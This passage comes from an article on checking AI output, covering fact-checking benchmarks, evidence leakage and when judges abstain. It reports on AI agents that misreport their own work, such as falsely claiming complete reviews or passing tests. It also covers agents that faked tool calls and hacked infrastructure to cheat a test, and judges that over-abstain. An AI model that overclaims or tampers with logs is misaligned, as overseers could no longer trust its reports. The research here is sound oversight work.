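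Some claims need more than one search. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, give the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France". One passage names Mira as the founder, another gives Alder as Mira's birthplace, and a third describes Alder as a city in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single search may well miss it. In agentic search, a language model reads the first results and decides what to look for next, in this case Alder's location.

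### When no counter-evidence exists

All of these methods assume that somebody has written the evidence down. The assumption holds for FEVER's refuted claims, which annotators derived from Wikipedia. To refute the claim that Telemundo is an English-language network, a checker only needs the page about Telemundo.

The false claims people actually spread are often different. For example, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production doesn't kill sharks until there was a rumour that it did. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, looked at how professionals refute such claims. They sampled 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes, and set aside 25 that required something other than checking text, such as spotting a doctored image. For the other 75, they read the full fact-checking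 article and identified the main strategy used to refute the claim.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's own source or reasoning did not support it | 35 | 46.7% |
| Found evidence that directly contradicted it | 20 | 26.7% |
| Traced it to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Found no trusted evidence for it | 5 | 6.7% |
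| Relied on expert statements | 1 | 1.3% |

Fact-checkers refuted only 27% of the claims with direct counter-evidence, the only kind that most automated checkers look for. For 65%, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. Glockner and colleagues call this a "source guarantee", an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's actual reason for the claim.

One of their examples is a claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures. The protest was real, but it was about gas extraction. A news report on the gas protest doesn't contradict the claim, since both protests could have happened. It refutes the claim only if the checker knows that both describe the same event. A checker that searches by the claim's wording can't establish this, because it would already have to know that the claim is false to recognise the report as the claim's source.

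The sample is small, and the researchers admit that some claims fit more than one strategy. The sample also consists of claims that professionals thought worth checking, which are probably harder to refute than a language model's ordinary mistakes. If a model gets a date wrong, a search will usually find the right one. The shark problem should arise more often when a model writes about something obscure or new, such as an unpublished result or a person with almost no public record.

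### Scores that depend on leaked evidence

Automated checkers scored surprisingly well on real claims, given how often direct counter-evidence is missing. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) found an early sign of a problem with these checkers. They took claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and the snippets from the top ten Google results for each claim, then removed results from the site that had supplied the claim. They trained models on the claim alone, the snippets alone, or both. A model that reasons about evidence should do best when given the claim and the snippets together.

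Hansen and colleagues' strongest model, BERT, did best on PolitiFact without seeing the claim. It scored 0.36 macro-F1 from the search snippets alone, 0.29 from the claim and snippets together, and 0.28 from the claim alone. On Snopes the three versions were nearly tied. The researchers point out that the same pages might come up for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat", and a model that ignores the claim can't get both right.

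Leaked evidence explains much of this. Removing one fact-checker's site doesn't remove the other fact-checkers who covered the same claim, or the blogs and social media posts that repeated their findings. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, the dataset Hansen's team had taken its claims from. They searched the evidence for the web addresses of fact-checking sites and for giveaway phrases such as "fake news", and found leaks for 69.7% of the claims. They also read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32. After a small correction for false alarms, an estimated 77% of all the claims had leaked evidence. Only five of the 100 claims they read had refuting evidence and no leak.

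Glockner and colleagues then trained BERT on the snippets and tested it separately on claims with and without detected leaks. On PolitiFact it scored 59.2 micro-F1 (the percentage of correct verdicts) with leaked evidence and 23.0 without. PolitiFact has six verdicts, and the most common covers about a fifth of its claims, so 23.0 is barely better than always choosing that verdict. The gap was smaller on Snopes, 67.6 against 53.7, but most Snopes claims are false, so a model can do well there by answering "false". The two groups contain different claims, which could account for some of the gap, but the researchers also tested the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence and confirmed the effect.

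BERT is tiny by current standards, and it learned these habits from training on the verdicts. A modern language model that only reads the evidence won't learn them in the same way, but it can still copy the verdict from a fact-checking article, and it may have memorized the outcome from its training data. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) treats memory and late evidence as two leaks that researchers need to measure separately.

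Newer datasets are designed to keep leaks out. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) drops results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and sets the search engine to return only pages from before the claim. This helps, but *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* cites 2026 work in which search engines' date filters still let later pages through. Even careful benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well a checker would do on a claim nobody has checked.

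In daily use, a checker should rely on an existing fact-check whenever it can. But most of what an overseer wants to check is new model output that no journalist has fact-checked, so the score without leaks is the better guide to how a checker will perform on it.

### When the judge has the evidence and still gets it wrong

In one case from Pavlíček and colleagues, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them. The judge correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim and labelled the passage accordingly, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic consistency check found no passage backing this verdict and changed it to NEI (not enough information). Anyone who saw only the final answer would assume that the search had failed.

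To find out how common such cases are, the researchers took 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a follow-up with claims written to fool checkers) and 100 from AVeriTeC. They checked each claim against a small and a full collection of evidence. The small collections contained only the annotators' evidence: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and a handful of questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The full collections contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents. The judge, Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters, was given at most eight passages per claim. The researchers saved those passages and recorded the verdict before and after the automatic checks, so they could trace where each error began.

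With the small collections, a single hybrid search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. In 34 of these cases it answered NEI although the annotators had marked the claim as supported or refuted, and in 33 of the 34 the judge had the complete evidence. The judge chose NEI in 15 of those 33. In the other 18, the automatic checks changed its definite verdict to NEI.

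Most of the judge's own 15 errors came from demanding explicit proof. It would not rule out that a film was horror when the evidence described it as science fiction. It did not accept a story's origin on a satirical site as proof that the story was false. It also failed to divide one stated number by another to check a percentage. (Claude proposed these categories from the saved replies, and nobody validated them independently.) Some of these refusals are defensible. A film can be both science fiction and horror, and FEVER's own annotators were told to answer NEI for "Shakira is Canadian" for much the same reason.

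The automatic checks were four rules meant to stop the checker from asserting anything it couldn't back up:

- A definite verdict needs at least one passage that the judge has marked as pointing the same way.
- A "supported" verdict needs evidence that covers the whole claim.
- Passages that point in opposite directions require a verdict of "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires such passages.
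- If the claim reports what somebody said, a second review asks whether the passages establish who said it and when.

A verdict that broke a rule became NEI. With the small collections, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine were wrong both before and after. The rules made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims, but on AVeriTeC they cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than the 66 a program would have got by answering "refuted" every time.

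The fourth rule caused most of the harm, blocking ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It was triggered by a list of reporting verbs, so it mistook the noun "states" for a verb in a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states". The bug is easy to fix, but in the accuracy score its effect looked the same as overcaution by the judge. Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend dropping such rules, since a verdict that nobody can tie to a passage is of little use to a reader. For replies like the Labor Day one, they suggest taking the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages, which would have corrected all five such cases among the 33.

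The researchers also gave identical passages to ten judges from eight model families, with between 9 and 122 billion parameters. All ten had the same problem, with between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted ending as NEI. The judge itself chose NEI in most of these cases. Larger models weren't reliably better. The three Qwen models, with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters, ended with 17, 37 and 28 NEI verdicts on these claims, respectively. The effect of the rules ranged from four correct verdicts gained to fifteen lost, depending on how carefully each model filled in the fields that the rules check. For eight of the ten models, the verdict sometimes contradicted the model's own reading of the passages.

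This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the researchers didn't check whether the passages contained complete evidence, so some of the NEI verdicts may have been right. None of the ten models was a leading one in late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how the strongest judges would perform.

### What changes when the search gets harder

Against the full collections, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The search seems to be a large part of the problem on AVeriTeC, but it isn't on the two Wikipedia datasets, FEVER and FEVER 2.0. Across those two, the checker got 101 of the 128 claims with evidence right in both conditions.

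Almost all of the drop in correct verdicts on Wikipedia came from the 65 claims labelled NEI, where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. The small collections had nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, so NEI was the easy answer. With all of Wikipedia, the checker found related pages and reached a definite verdict. The judge may have read too much into those pages, or the checker may have found evidence that the annotators missed, as happened in the 2018 FEVER competition. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check which.

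For the claims that did have evidence, the table shows where the checker lost it, with all three datasets together.

| Errors on claims with evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Judge had the complete evidence | 56 | 20 |
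| Total | 62 | 90 |

In the last row, "complete" for the full AVeriTeC collections means only that the judge received at least one passage from every web page the annotators had cited, and it may have been the wrong passage. Missing pages didn't always lead to a wrong verdict. The checker got 23 of 60 AVeriTeC claims right even though at least one cited page was absent from the collection.

More elaborate searching didn't recover the loss. The most ambitious version, an agent that chose its own search methods and decided when to stop, made 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search. It scored 4 points higher than the single search on FEVER, 5.4 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance, and running the single search twice with the same settings changed 32 of 293 verdicts. On 714 further Wikipedia claims,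 the agent scored 1.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +2.1.

The agent had room to improve on the single search, which had failed to return complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims. But a compressed nine-billion-parameter model planned the agent's searches, and a stronger model would probably plan them better. The researchers had also used all 293 claims, though not the 714 extra ones, while developing the system, which could have affected the results in either direction. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that small models waste extra searches, but poor evidence about what the best current agents can do.

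The method should carry over to stronger checkers more easily than the numbers. A developer can find out whether the search or the judge needs work by saving the passages given to the judge and its verdict before any automatic checks, both of which are easy to keep.

### Asking the claimant how it knows

According to Glockner and colleagues, journalists consider "How do you know that?" the central question in verification. An overseer with access to a model's sources and logs can have the source guarantee that other automated checkers lack. If a model writes that people in Holland protested against COVID-19 measures, and the log shows that its only source was an article about gas extraction, the overseer can reject the claim without finding a page that contradicts it.

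The log is less useful when the model answers from memory. The model's training data may contain the source, but usually neither the model nor the overseer can identify it.

When a report cites its sources, the easiest check is to read each cited page and see whether it supports the sentence. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three gaps in this approach. Some reports have no citations, reports with citations still leave many claims uncited, and a cited page can be wrong even when it supports the claim. The paper's checker also covers uncited claims. It divides a report into segments, picks out statements about things like numbers, dates and events, and has an agent built on GPT-5-mini search the web for evidence on each one. The agent then labels the statement Right, Wrong or Unknown.

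They ran it on 900 reports from nine commercial research tools, collected between August and November 2025. The share of statements labelled Right ranged from 59% for Perplexity to 82% for Manus. Unknown was more common than Wrong for all nine tools. An average report from Gemini-2.5-Pro, for example, contained 87 statements, of which 67 were Right, 4 Wrong and 16 Unknown.

A statement in Wang and colleagues' experiment could be Unknown because no evidence exists, because the search missed the evidence, or because the judge was too cautious to accept it. The experiment doesn't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't quite support their conclusion that weakly grounded claims are a bigger risk than outright errors. Judges in the Pavlíček experiments often answered NEI (not enough information) even when they had the evidence, so the judge's caution deserves more attention as an explanation than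 it gets.

Four experts labelled 80 of the statements and agreed with the checker on 73%, counting Wrong and Unknown as the same answer. An expert assisted by GPT-5.2 then re-examined 20 of the disagreements and sided with the checker on 70%. This is encouraging, but 20 statements is a very small sample, and GPT-5.2 may make the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini because they come from the same developer.

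An overseer has reason to use both citation checks and independent searches. Suppose the invented answer about a drug trial cites a company press release for the 40% cut in admissions. If the release gives that figure, the claim passes the citation check, but an independent search might find a smaller figure in the published trial. If the release gives no figure, the citation check shows that the model had no basis for its claim, even if 40% happens to be right. In that case, an independent search would mark the claim correct and miss the model's lack of support for it. The independent search also takes far more work, since the agent may take up to 30 turns.

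### Checking what agents say about their own work

AI agents that write software finish by reporting what they did, with statements such as "all tests pass" or "I reviewed every file". A log of the agent's commands and their output can often confirm these statements, though no web page can. With such a log, finding the evidence is fairly easy, and most of the difficulty is in judging whether it supports the statement.

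*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on file-review tasks such as a security audit of a billing service. Each set of files was small enough to fit in the model's context window. A program then checked the log to see which files each agent had read. It leniently counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, either claiming a complete review (52.8%) or not mentioning the gap (27.5%).

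The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but the admission warned their readers.

These rates don't describe agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small repositories that each offered a shortcut, and most of the 14 agent configurations it tested never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Agents are presumably more likely to overclaim when the task is more tedious.

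Reports from ordinary work fall in between. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. They also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and found that about 69% overstated the work's success. Outright invention was less common, and many of the false claims appeared alongside real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the proposal the user wanted to update hadn't changed.

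To check the claim "all tests pass", a checker therefore has to determine whether the agent ran the tests, whether the output shows that they passed, and whether those tests support the report's conclusion. A program can often answer the first two questions from the log. *Low-Cost Assays*, for instance, counts the runs in which an agent claims that tests pass without having run any. The third question takes judgement. One agent in Yang's data tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

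Yang and colleagues built a checker for such reports with GPT-6 Astra, which they told to look for the specific kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The list of errors may not explain the whole gain, because the two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as answer format. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with their checker.

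One of its false alarms resembles the refusal to rule out that a science-fiction film was a horror film. An agent had run a standard installation command and reported that the command created a certain file, as it normally does. The checker flagged the claim because the agent never confirmed that the file existed, but the human annotators accepted the claim.

An overseer with limited time should probably start with claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports about building or improving an agent, and all nine claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. Common benchmarks do little to encourage such admissions. A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives an agent the same mark for inventing a tool's output as for reporting that the tool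 failed (*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 2026).

Logs are limited as evidence because they show what the agent saw, which may be out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "done" when the work was complete according to its context but not in the repository, and recommends confirming a result with the system that holds it. In another of Yang's cases, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check that had tested the previous version.

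An agent may also tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an evaluation organisation, into a 2026 incident. Agents trying to cheat on a test had hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. The log is therefore good evidence only if software outside the agent's control records it.

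People who don't work for a system's developer often have no log to read. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate scientific research. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records that a reviewer would need to reproduce a result had been released for only 38%.

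## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Evidence is often relevant to a claim without showing whether it is true. A checker should then return NEI (not enough information), but in many experiments models returned "supported" or "refuted" anyway. This is partly because many of the datasets used to train and test them contain NEI examples that a model can recognize without comparing the evidence with the claim.

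### Claims, evidence and abstention

An NEI verdict depends on both the claim and the evidence retrieved, so a better search can change it. Suppose a claim that a drug cut hospital admissions by 40% is true. If the search returns the published results, the right verdict is "supported", but if it returns only a description of how the trial recruited patients, the right verdict is NEI.

*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia entries written by language models, warns that a naive judge confuses "evidence does not mention X" with "evidence refutes X", which inflates the count of false claims. The paper's prompt lets the judge answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, such as a different founding date.

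Abstention is a decision by the checker, which may abstain with complete evidence or return a definite verdict with almost none. These cases should be kept apart because they need different responses. A refuted claim needs a correction, an NEI claim needs another search, and an abstention despite good evidence needs a better judge. Conflicting evidence is a separate case. Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that further searching won't fix a judge that already has both sides and reports only one.

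A checker can also decide whether the evidence is enough before deciding whether it supports or refutes a claim. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) applies this approach to question answering. It defines a text as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A checker can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, and a text that gives a wrong answer still counts as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched the human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A developer could therefore run this check as a separate step before the judge.

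### Deleting part of the evidence

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether fact-checking models change their verdict when important information is removed from the evidence. They trained three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on the FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC datasets. HoVer's claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and VitaminC's come from edits that changed the facts in a Wikipedia sentence.

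The researchers started with claims that all three models had judged correctly. A program then deleted a whole sentence of the evidence or a phrase that could be removed while keeping the sentence grammatical, such as a date, number, adverb or subordinate clause. Crowd workers decided whether the remaining text still settled the claim.

For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. If the word "heavily" is deleted from the evidence, the evidence shows only that he revised it, so the verdict should become "not enough information" (NEI). When deleting an adverbial modifier like this left too little evidence, the models detected this only 21% of the time, compared with 63% for deleted dates. This weakness is worrying in a checker of model output, because what a model wrote often differs from what its source supports by only a small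 qualifier.

The models' most common error was treating incomplete evidence as enough. In 1,000 cases where all three models judged the remaining evidence sufficient, the crowd workers disagreed in 430. In another 1,000 cases where all three answered "not enough information" (NEI), the workers agreed in 972. The researchers chose equal numbers of each kind, so 43% is not the error rate to expect in ordinary use. When the models agreed that the evidence was still enough, they were wrong in 69% of the cases with a deleted sentence, compared with 26% of those with a deleted phrase.

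Atanasova and colleagues then used deletions to make new training examples. They labelled shortened evidence NEI if the two models they weren't training both gave that verdict. They also picked a distracting sentence that shared many words with the claim. They kept the original label when they added this sentence to the full evidence, and used NEI when it was the only evidence. Training on these examples raised macro-F1 on the deletion test by 5.6 to 16.8 points. The largest gain was BERT's on HoVer, from 58.2 to 75.0. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17.8, which doesn't match its table of results.) Scores on the original test claims also rose slightly, so the models didn't become more cautious at the expense of ordinary accuracy.

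The models rejected evidence that belonged to a different claim much more easily than evidence that was on the right subject and nearly complete. Even before the extra training, they answered "not enough information" (NEI) to the mismatched evidence between 70% and 85% of the time on FEVER and VitaminC.

### Easy and hard NEI examples

Anyone who builds a fact-checking dataset has to choose what evidence to attach to the NEI claims. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested how much this choice matters. They used claims from SciFact and built the NEI examples in five ways:

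- Placeholder: a fixed marker in place of any evidence.
- Random: evidence from an unrelated claim.
- Position-biased: sentences from predictable places in an abstract that do not settle the claim.
- Near miss: text that a keyword search ranks highly for the claim but that does not settle it.
- Cited: text from a paper cited for the claim, but not the sentences that settle it.

They trained one judge on each kind, using the small language model DeBERTa, and tested every judge on all five kinds. Each test set had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 "not enough information" (NEI) examples, and only the evidence for the NEI examples differed between test sets.

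Near misses can accidentally contain evidence for or against a claim, so two annotators checked 250 of the near-miss and cited examples. They found that 223 were insufficient and 27 supported or refuted the claim. They classed 195 of the 223 as hard, and 54 of those belonged to claims the judges had not trained on. The table shows each judge's results on those 54 and its F1 score for NEI on the kind of example it had trained on.

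| NEI examples in training | NEI F1, same kind | Hard cases recognized | Called supported | Called refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0% | 87% | 13% |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| Random | 0.995 | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Near miss | 0.675 | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Cited | 0.578 | 68% | 7% | 25% |

The judge trained on placeholders scored perfectly on its own kind of test but recognized none of the 54 hard cases. It had learned to detect missing text, which is useless once the search returns something. The two judges with the lowest scores on their own kind of test did by far the best on the hard cases, so a developer who picked a judge by its NEI score could easily pick the worst one.

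Two other small models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, also recognized none of the hard cases after training on placeholders. RoBERTa called 87% of them supported, like DeBERTa, while SciBERT called 57% supported and 43% refuted. The tendency to answer "supported" is therefore common but not universal. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a judge may mistake overlapping wording for support. Wrongly answering "supported" is the more dangerous error for an overseer because it lets unsupported claims through.

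They describe these errors as high-confidence misclassification, but on average DeBERTa gave "supported" a probability of 0.54, "refuted" 0.45 and NEI 0.01. It ruled out NEI with high confidence but only slightly favored "supported" over "refuted". A rule that withheld any verdict below, say, 80% confidence would have caught most of its false "supported" verdicts.

Training on a mixture of all five kinds worked best, with 92% of the hard cases recognized, compared with 18% for a mixture of only the easy kinds.

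Fine-tuning can make larger models lose their ability to recognize when evidence is insufficient. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, recognized 96% of the hard cases when Qiu and colleagues prompted it without fine-tuning. Some of that came from overusing the "not enough information" (NEI) label, which it gave to 45% of the main test examples when 35% deserved it. After they fine-tuned it on 831 examples, of which 294 were NEI claims with placeholders, it recognized about 1% of the hard cases, and it failed in this way in all five training runs. When the same 294 claims came with near-miss and cited evidence instead, it recognized 90%.

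A developer might miss the damage and conclude that the training had worked, because some scores improved. After fine-tuning on placeholders, Qwen's NEI F1 on placeholder tests rose from 0.847 to 1.000, and its F1 on refuted claims rose from 0.532 to 0.645.

The study has clear limits. Its 54 cases all come from biomedical claims and were chosen for difficulty, the models are old, and the researchers fine-tuned only one general-purpose model, Qwen. In simpler tests on FEVER and HoVer, models trained on placeholders again scored perfectly on placeholders and zero on harder evidence. This is good evidence that training on easy examples can make a judge fail on harder ones, but it doesn't show much about how often that happens in commercial systems. Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting NEI scores separately for each kind of evidence, including the worst score, along with the rates of false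 "supported" and false "refuted" verdicts. Developers can do this with little extra work if they record how they made each example.

### Do current models abstain when they should?

Giving a model text to work from can make it more likely to answer. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without any text and on 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%. Much of this change was desirable because the text often contained the answer. But when it didn't, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining.

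These models date from 2024. Xu tested newer ones on a task closer to fact-checking, using the 35 claims labelled NEI in AVeriTeC's development set and the annotators' own evidence. The share of claims wrongly labelled "supported" or "refuted" was 9% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 20% for both Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small 4, and 29% for gpt-oss-120b. On 50 NEI claims from VitaminC, the rates ranged from 38% to 48%. The samples are small, and Xu turned off or minimized the models' reasoning, so the rates might be lower in normal use. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in AVeriTeC's second shared task scored above 0.1 on NEI or conflicting claims.

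Models don't always abstain when they recognize a problem with the evidence. Xu's judges also gave one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Xu then showed each judge the same evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether it supported both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 answered yes for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong this way, and quoted a passage for each side. The question didn't work reliably on the other two judges. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same problem in question answering, where frontier models abstained on only 19% to 41% of questions that lacked essential information.

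Better reasoning alone doesn't seem to make models abstain when they should. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a test of 20 models on 20 datasets, in which training models to reason lowered their abstention performance by 24% on average. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks, one they should carry out and one they should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at abstaining. Neither test is about fact-checking, and both predate the strongest models of late 2026.

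A simple instruction can greatly reduce unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions and gave them reference material that often covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling it to answer only from the material and to say when the material didn't cover something, the rate fell to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 90% to 6%, but the model also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts the material did cover.

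The remaining errors were subtler. The models tended to strengthen what the material said, turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers to covered parts, it found such additions in 2% of them, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same answers. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the result fits the 2022 finding about adverbs and suggests that models handle a complete gap in the evidence better than a missing qualifier such as "most".

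### When abstaining is worth the cost

How often a checker should abstain depends on what its mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given everything the checker has seen. Passing a false claim costs W, rejecting a true one costs R, and abstaining costs A, perhaps in a reviewer's time. The expected costs are:

pass: (1 − p)W

reject: pR

abstain: A

Abstaining is the cheapest choice when

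A/R < p < 1 − A/W

Xu traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1957 work on machines that read printed characters. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a wrong pass, 4 for a wrong rejection and 1 for an abstention. The checker should then pass claims that are more than 95% likely to be true, reject those that are less than 25% likely to be true and abstain on the rest.

| Probability that the claim is true | Cost of passing | Cost of rejecting | Cost of abstaining | Best choice |
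|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.4 | 3.92 | 1 | Pass |
| 80% | 4 | 3.2 | 1 | Abstain |
| 10% | 18 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |

The range in which abstaining is the best choice narrows as its penalty, A, rises, and disappears when A reaches WR/(W + R), about 3.3 here. A fixed penalty is also a simplification. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that it is a special case of handing the claim to another decision maker, whose mistakes may do more harm on some claims than on others.

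The same penalties can change how a developer should judge a cautious rule. In this example, replacing a right verdict with an abstention adds 1 to the total penalty, while replacing a wrong pass with an abstention subtracts 19. A rule that blocked up to 19 right verdicts for every wrong pass it blocked would therefore not raise the total penalty, although it would badly lower the checker's accuracy score.

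The rule can fail when the search finds no evidence. Suppose 96% of a model's claims are true. Without evidence, the checker may have no better estimate than 96%, so under the rule it would pass the claim. This would be a mistake if claims without evidence are false more often than others, which seems likely. In the FActScore tests, for instance, Wikipedia supported a much smaller share of ChatGPT's facts about obscure people than about well-known ones, although some of the unsupported facts may have been true. If only 70% of the claims without evidence are true, passing one leads to an average loss of 6, and abstaining is clearly better.

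A developer should therefore estimate p separately for claims that lack evidence, and the checker should report NEI even when its rule lets the claim through. Otherwise a reader can't distinguish a claim the checker confirmed from one it passed because the model is usually right.

The rule also needs a reliable value of p, and a judge's stated confidence is a poor estimate of it. Xu looked at 28 claims on which a panel of three models had given a one-sided verdict despite conflicting evidence. The panel's average confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.93 when it was right about claims with one-sided evidence. A threshold of 0.90 would have accepted 16 of the 28 errors. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a related problem in question answering. The signal that separates right answers from wrong ones doesn't also separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so one threshold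 can't make both distinctions.

Joren and colleagues combined two signals, the model's confidence in its answer and a separate rating of whether the text was sufficient. A simple statistical model turned these into one score, and the system abstained when the score was too low. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by more than 10 percentage points at some settings, but made no difference in one case.

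The researchers chose not to make the models abstain on every question with insufficient text, because the models answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly, through memory, inference or luck. That makes sense for an assistant whose users mainly want right answers. An overseer has more reason to abstain when the text is insufficient, because nobody can trace a lucky verdict back to evidence.

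### Testing a checker by changing its evidence

An overseer can test a checker without knowing how it works. The simplest test is to remove the passage that settles a claim and run the judge again. If the original verdict was "supported" and the remaining text no longer supports the claim, the verdict should change to "not enough information" (NEI).

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, automate this. The judge returns a verdict and lists the sentences it relied on. A program deletes those sentences and asks again, then repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds. One of their measures is:

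immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

Here a₀ is the judge's accuracy with all the evidence, and a₁ is its accuracy after the first deletion, scored against the original labels. If a judge gets 80 of 100 claims right and still gives the original label for 60 of them after the deletion, its sensitivity is 0.25. A judge that switched to NEI every time would have a sensitivity of 1.

Deng and colleagues found that models without special training often kept their verdicts round after round as evidence was deleted. In one case, the deleted sentence had supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, which Llama 3 8B could presumably have judged from memory. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* also found that judges decided some claims with the evidence withheld, so it doesn't count those verdicts as clear errors. A verdict from memory is a problem for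 an overseer even when it is correct, because the cited evidence isn't the reason for it.

A judge can also be right to keep its verdict after a deletion. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim but not every sentence that would settle it, so another sentence may support the claim just as well. Deleting in several rounds reduces this problem. Deng and colleagues train judges on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without the decisive sentences, where the correct answer is NEI. They first have three other models look for supporting sentences that the annotators missed. They report that this training made verdicts more dependent on the evidence across four datasets.

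The rest of the document should stay in place during the test. If an overseer deletes the only passage and leaves the field empty, they are running the placeholder test, on which a judge scored perfectly even though it recognized no hard cases.

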